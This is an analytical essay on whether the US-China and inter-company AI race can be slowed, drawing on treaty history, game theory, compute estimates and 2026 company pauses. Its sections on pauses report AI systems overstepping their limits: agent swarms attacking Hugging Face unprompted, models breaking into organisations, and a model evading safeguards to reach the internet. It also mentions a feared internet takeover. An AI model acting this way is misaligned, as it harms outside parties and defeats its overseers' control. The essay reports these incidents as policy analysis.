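Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, list the arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology with no ready substitute. British analysts, for example, thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there.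 The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look viable.

The Washington Naval Treaty comes closest to contradicting this claim, but its parties kept many battleships and could still build cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers. Powerful weapons without substitutes are also rare, so governments have had few chances to set the missing precedent.

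China may not be pursuing the same goal as the American companies. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about a single race to artificial general intelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a similar strategy but leaves open whether China prefers it or is adapting to a shortage of chips. If China prefers it, China would give up less than the United States under a limit on frontier training. If the shortage explains it, China may become more interested in the frontier as it gets more chips.

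### Danger and disagreement

Fear of a catastrophe gives governments a reason to stop, but only if they share it. In the earlier game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a catastrophe worth −20, a government whose rival stops does better to stop too if it puts the risk from racing above 8 per cent. Two governments that both put the risk at 10 per cent could therefore agree to stop.

If one government puts the risk at 2 per cent and the other at 20, their average estimate is higher than before. But the less worried government races, because it expects a payoff of 4.5 from racing against a rival that has stopped and only 3 from stopping too. The more worried government then races as well, because it expects −4 if it stops alone and −3.2 if it races. Stopping alone doesn't make it safer, since in the model the danger is the same whether one side races or both. Disagreement about the risk can therefore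 keep two governments racing when they could both have stopped if they had agreed on a lower, moderate estimate.

The outcome changes if a government can reduce the danger by stopping alone. The more worried side would do better to stop if that alone could cut the risk from 20 per cent to below 16 per cent.

Americans disagreed about the danger in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on companies to slow down, while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes Chinese commentators who saw both positions as attempts to hold China back. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was repeating a Chinese state newspaper, so these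 comments are not evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But they show why an American warning may fail to persuade China, since the United States would gain if China alone believed it and stopped. Research that scientists in both countries trust could do more for an agreement than research that only raises one side's estimate of the risk.

### Who is at the frontier

Two countries, the United States and China, and roughly ten companies matter most in AI competition. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. In its data to December 2025, Google DeepMind's best model scored 154, OpenAI's 152, Anthropic's 150 and xAI's 147. The best Chinese models scored about 145. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours counts six leading AI companies in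 China.

Computing power is even more concentrated. The United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million H100 chips in October 2026, according to rough estimates in *The Lithography Lever*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk. China had the equivalent of about a million in chips of its own design and could access almost another million in data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

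China's models are much closer to the frontier than its share of the chips would suggest. On Epoch's index they have trailed American models by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Stanford's AI Index puts the performance gap at only 2.7 per cent. Both measures can be right, because a small gap in scores can take months of work to close.

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Two of these open-weight models also scored about 145 on Epoch's index in 2025, so open models were about as far behind the frontier as China was. This may change, because China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026).

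Having few leaders should make an agreement easier, because each can expect the others to notice if it breaks the terms. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that companies, unlike states, are subject to domestic law, so a government that wanted to comply could force its developers to do so. But if two states are decisive, either can block an agreement, and other countries can't outvote them as they did the whaling countries. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes "dual AI races", in which companies also compete fiercely with one another. Each government would therefore have to restrain all its own companies at once.

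The number of developers at the frontier could stay small while many more become able to build a model as dangerous as today's. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of compute, but the compute needed to reach any fixed level keeps falling. Early in 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, which raised national security concerns because of its potential for cyberattacks. In June a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai) predicted that China would have an equally capable model before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

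China's shortage of chips may not last either. In 2024–25 it imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year, which are less advanced than the extreme ultraviolet machines it cannot buy. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft tells ChinaTalk that if China keeps importing immersion machines at that rate, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade.

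### If only one side slows down

An analysis in ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, whereas fatalists expect any country that slows down to be overtaken. It estimates that China is 6–7 months behind but would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The analysis calls following American work "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else.

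The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, another think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute calculates that China recovers half of that lead through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. Chinese developers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price, and they learn from published research or stolen secrets.

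Sixteen is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. If American developers gave up half their compute, their lead might shrink from about seven months to about four. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might not shrink the lead at all, because if American companies kept each model private for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

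A lead won't last indefinitely, however. If American developers slow to a fraction p of their former pace while Chinese developers keep theirs, a lead of G months lasts G/(1 − p) months. At half pace, the present lead of about seven months would last 14 months. If China could no longer benefit from American work, the effective lead would be about 13.5 months and would last 27 months at half pace. If the United States stopped, China would catch up in between seven months and just over a year. The United States could therefore slow down alone for long enough to hold serious negotiations, but it would have little time for them if it halted alone.

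This is only a rough calculation. Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time China will need to reach the current American level, which depends on its future chips and talent and on how much AI speeds up research. The evidence on distillation is also scarce. ChinaTalk suggests the American lead may be about two months longer than public releases indicate, because American companies often withhold their best models for months.

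China seems to have learned most from American models in coding, where it is also closest to catching up. This weakens the case for a slowdown by the United States alone, because a good coding model can help to build its successor. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers keep what they gain from each American model they distil, just as AI may be about to accelerate research. MiniMax claims that one of its models assisted in its own training. If such models become good enough, China could speed up even without more advanced American models to learn from.

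American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow China, because China would already be relying on its own work.

The argument also assumes that all the leading American developers slow down together. If only one company slowed down, its American rivals would be close behind, and they have far more chips than the Chinese companies do. An American slowdown would mainly delay models more capable than today's, and China could still reach the current frontier.

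Even so, according to ChinaTalk's analysis, a leader who slows down may also slow the followers who learn from it. The simplest fatalist argument rests on the mistaken assumption that each competitor's speed is independent of the others'.

### How much time there is

AI has recently been advancing faster than it did a few years ago. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, a gain of 24 points in 29 months. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167, a further gain of 17 points in 13 months.

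By that standard the four agreements were slow. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and 23 between the first nuclear bomb and the Nonproliferation Treaty. The whaling convention was 36 years old when its members voted for the moratorium. The Biological Weapons Convention was the fastest. It opened for signature 29 months after Nixon renounced biological weapons, but its negotiators had dropped inspections. At the pace of the past year, Epoch's index would rise by about 38 points in 29 months, almost as much as it rose between GPT-4 and Astra.

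Negotiations can take less time than these intervals suggest, because governments spent much of that time not trying to reach an agreement. Diplomats finished the Washington Naval Treaty in less than three months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban.

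The Council adds that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. A crisis also doesn't guarantee a strong agreement. The 1963 test ban was only partial, and the Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima. If the first AI disaster were irreversible, it would be too late to learn from it.

Governments can slow AI development before they finish a treaty. Over 29 months, Epoch's index would rise by 19 points instead of 38 at half the recent pace. The first ozone limits were also too weak to solve the problem, but they gave the parties limits they could tighten later.

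### A deal that would keep China second

The American lead makes a slowdown look safer to the United States and less attractive to China, because the gap remains if both countries slow down equally. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They wrote it after several unreleased AI models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development unless it agrees to a mutual slowdown.

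Suppose, for example, that overtaking the United States is worth 10 to China, losing an open race is worth 2, and a deal that keeps China second is worth 3 because it makes a catastrophe less likely. China then prefers to race if it thinks its chance of overtaking is above one in eight. A credible threat that pushes that chance below one in eight could persuade China to sign, and so could a better offer.

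The United States might be reluctant too. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state that doesn't know whether it will win a race has reason to limit the race, in case it loses. As it becomes more confident of winning, it wants fewer limits, or limits that mainly keep others out. A clear American lead could therefore make both countries less willing to accept an equal slowdown.

Rivals have resisted unequal terms before. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and Japan eventually abandoned the naval treaty that gave it a smaller fleet. Chinese officials and advisers may not find the later nuclear agreements encouraging either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls mentioning Cold War nuclear coordination to someone in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

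The threat to slow China's AI development would have some force, because American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to an estimate by 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies rent many of these chips abroad. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that in November 2026 the American government issued a rule aimed at overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute. Lithography machines could provide further leverage.

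But this leverage may be shrinking. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, while foreign suppliers' share will fall to 21 per cent from 34 per cent a year earlier. The forecast probably differs so much from the estimate by 80,000 Hours because it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

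Salib's remedy also requires the United States to hold back or lift restrictions if China agrees to a deal. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead that is "as large as possible", which gives China little reason to help slow the race. In September 2026 the American trade representative said his side had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in trade talks. If those controls will stay in place whatever China does, agreeing to slow down would not get them lifted. Letting China's share of computing power rise during a deal would answer China's objection more directly, but the United States would have to accept a smaller lead.

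### The four cases and AI compared

| | Ozone | Nuclear nonproliferation | Biological weapons | Whaling | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain forgone** | Small compared with the health benefits | Large for some states, small for many | Small for nuclear powers | Small by 1982 | Possibly enormous |
| **Substitutes** | Other chemicals, within years | Protection by an ally | Nuclear weapons | Vegetable oils and petroleum products | Narrower AI for many uses, nothing for dominance |
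| **Decisive actors** | A few producers, later China and India | Two superpowers and about 40 capable states | Mainly two superpowers | A handful of whaling countries | Two states and about ten companies |
| **Detectability** | High, through air samples | Fairly high for nuclear material | Low | High with observers on board | High for huge sites, low for small ones |
| **Visible harm before agreement** | Antarctic ozone hole | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Japanese attacks in China, decades earlier | Collapse of whale populations | Cyberattacks, but no catastrophe |
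| **Time taken or available** | 13 years from first warning to protocol | 23 years from first bomb to treaty | 29 months from Nixon's decision to signing | 36 years from convention to vote | Unknown, with large advances every year |

The differences in stakes and speed support fatalism about halting an AI race. The leading powers in the four cases never gave up anything they expected to bring as much wealth and power as many people now expect from AI. They also had years to negotiate, and usually years to correct a weak agreement. China's fear of permanently coming second adds a problem that the ozone and whaling agreements did not have.

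The small number of decisive actors is a reason to think an AI race can be halted, although it helps only if both the United States and China take part. China's reliance on American chips and models is another reason, because it gives the United States some room to slow down first. Even the expected winner has a reason to hold back, because it risks losing control of AI.

It is uncertain whether that reason is strong enough, because governments disagree about the danger and no catastrophe has yet occurred that might settle it. It is also uncertain how easily a dangerous model could be detected, since that depends on how much compute it will need. The time left is uncertain too, because test scores measure how quickly models are improving but not how far they are from the point at which an agreement would come too late.

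## Restraint so far by AI companies and governments

The AI race has begun to provide its own evidence about whether rivals hold back. In 2026, companies repeatedly held back unilaterally, regardless of what others did. They also made several conditional offers, promising to hold back if others did too. Nobody made a binding agreement, which would have obliged each party to the others and set consequences for breaking it.

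| 2026 | Event | Kind | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | End of a unilateral commitment | Replaced by a more flexible policy |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Unilateral | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training | Unilateral | Several weeks |
| September | Amodei proposes pacing AI | Unilateral on outside evaluators, conditional on speed | No agreed limit |
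| September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Unilateral | No end date announced |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unilateral | Planned October release |
| September | White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Internal controls and audits |
| September | US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreement to talk | No limit on development |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss military AI | Unwritten understanding | Humans stay involved in decisions |
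| November | Anthropic delays its next model | Unilateral | At least six weeks |
| November | OpenAI proposes shared limits | Conditional offer | No level, inspector or penalty |

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Until February 2026, the company promised to unilaterally pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before reaching it, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

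A new version, released on 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, and that a company that slows down alone falls behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

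This is the clearest case so far of competition undoing restraint in AI. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this outcome for a player that promises to stop regardless of what its rival does. But no rival had promised Anthropic anything in return, so the episode is evidence about unilateral pledges, not agreements.

Anthropic also held back its strongest model over safety concerns, but it released a version of that model four days before applying to go public, according to The Next Web. The timing suggests commercial pressure, though it doesn't show that the released version was unsafe.

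### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

OpenAI's pause was narrow. For two weeks, it stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run started.

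Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Drivers can slow down without losing their place because the rule binds everyone, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no assurance that their competitors would slow down too.

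OpenAI's broadest pause came in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. The Associated Press reported that the company stopped all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

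OpenAI would have had good reasons to do all this even without rivals, because a model that attacks outsiders exposes its owner to lawsuits and is hard to sell. These pauses therefore show that a company will give up time in a race when its own system malfunctions, but not that it would hold back a system that seemed to work. A company also gives up less of its lead by shelving a release than by stopping research, because rivals can't learn from a model they never see.

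Some pauses are unrelated to safety. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

### Offers to slow down together

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about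 the danger from them. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed to only one part of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Under the rest of the plan, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause, and a model would need evidence of specific safety properties to pass each one.

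Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, also disagreed.

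Of these replies, only Altman's included a promise that outsiders could check. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between inspection and secrecy among hostile states, whereas here it has appeared between companies and evaluators they invited.

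Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. Altman had discussed a voluntary joint pause with his staff, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether one would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The lack of a joint pause therefore doesn't prove that the companies would refuse one, although a reluctant company could also use the legal uncertainty as an excuse.

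On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how far AI may surpass people and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also argued that without shared standards, a company that slows down cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word in a text, but its chief scientist admits that developers' figures are hard to compare. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated only when they knew the threshold for disaster, so the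 companies would need a clearer limit.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a second essay published the same day, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. He says no security incident prompted the decision, which makes it the best test so far of whether a company will make sacrifices for caution when nothing has gone wrong.

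*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in his group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can still develop improvements to use later. This figure and the six-week estimate could both be roughly right, because the delay may set back one model by six weeks, at some sacrifice to Anthropic, while barely changing how soon AI becomes dangerous.

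A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic's delay is real, since the company may have just finished pretraining other models and would perhaps have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. But dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei also says he will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January.

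Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent that day, but a broker also recommended them and they joined a major stock index, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. Slowing down might help the leading companies financially, because each new model costs more than the last.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If each model would otherwise take 60 days to help build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and reduce the pace by 19 per cent. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would halve the pace, so the rule has more effect the faster AI improves itself. The actual effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model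 while they waited.

Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule as AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later than it otherwise would. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months.

### Whether anyone slowed because a rival did

No company is known to have slowed down because a rival did. OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents. Anthropic's pause in August followed incidents at both companies, and Amodei attributes the November delay to a decision to hold the next model to a higher standard. He argues that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, which is a reason to learn from a rival's accident but not to match its pause.

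OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators is the closest example of reciprocity. It supports Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. But giving evaluators access doesn't have to slow a developer down, so the promise doesn't show that companies would match a rival's slowdown.

OpenAI's September pause may have made Anthropic's delay less risky, since one of its main rivals had also lost time. Neither company has said that this influenced Anthropic. Even if it did, delaying because a rival's setback makes it safer is different from slowing down in return for a rival's restraint.

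### What governments have agreed

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

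A few days earlier, Trump and President Xi had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House has not said what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. If the agreement doesn't specify this, either government could leave an incident unreported without violating it.

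The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had helped set up the channel, later told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks includes this. When President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing. The new understanding would cover far more decisions, but outsiders have only the American account of it, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to approving a machine's recommendation.

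The American government has refused to slow AI development. Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he accepts that it has bad elements and needs watching. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports talks with China but says they must not "drift toward global governance".

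The Chinese government's position is less clear. Chinese state media expressed suspicion of American motives in September, but this was neither an official refusal to slow down nor an offer to do so.

Opinion within the American government varies. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he thinks the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

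### Early steps or cheap ones

Optimists can compare these events to the weak measures that came before earlier treaties. The hotline of June 1963 limited no weapons, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol imposed them two years later. On this reading, embedded evaluators and the incident channel could become the first parts of a system that later limits AI development.

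Studying only the early steps that preceded successful treaties makes such steps seem more promising than they are. India and Pakistan set up a military hotline in 1971, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow didn't cause that year's test ban, which governments had been negotiating for years. The hotline and the test ban both followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and American and Chinese leaders have not shared a comparable scare over AI.

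No AI developer has yet been offered an enforceable deal in which its main rivals would slow down too, so we don't know whether any would refuse one. Fatalists can argue that restraint has survived only where it required little sacrifice, which explains the record well but has hardly been tested. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge when it feared falling behind, OpenAI stopped when its models were misbehaving, and the two governments agreed to talk without agreeing to slow down.

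Small, cheap steps are what both readings predict for the first months. They differ about what happens when restraint becomes expensive.

| What to watch | If these are early steps | If restraint gives way when it costs a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | It continues past January if safeguards are not ready, even if a rival is gaining | It ends in January whatever the state of the safeguards |
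| The next pause by a leading developer | At least one rival slows down in response | Rivals use the time to pull ahead |
| Embedded evaluators | They get fuller access and can publish a breach | Access shrinks as the secrets become more valuable |
| American law | Congress sets limits with penalties for all leading developers | Rules stay voluntary or exempt the leaders |
| US-China talks | The governments define and report incidents, then put a limit in writing | The talks continue without any limit |

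Some of these would be more informative than others. A new law could protect established companies from competitors without slowing anyone down, and a government might report an incident only to embarrass its rival. The strongest evidence for the optimists would be a developer or government that gave up a lead it could have kept, without an accident forcing it to, because others had agreed to do the same. If a leader rejected such a deal even though it could check that the others were complying, that would be the strongest evidence for the fatalists.

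The optimistic reading also needs a deadline, because without one its supporters could call any number of fruitless talks an early step. Nine years passed between the 1963 hotline and SALT I, which would be far too long at AI's present pace. Some evidence may come in January 2027, when Anthropic decides whether to resume pretraining and a new Congress takes office.
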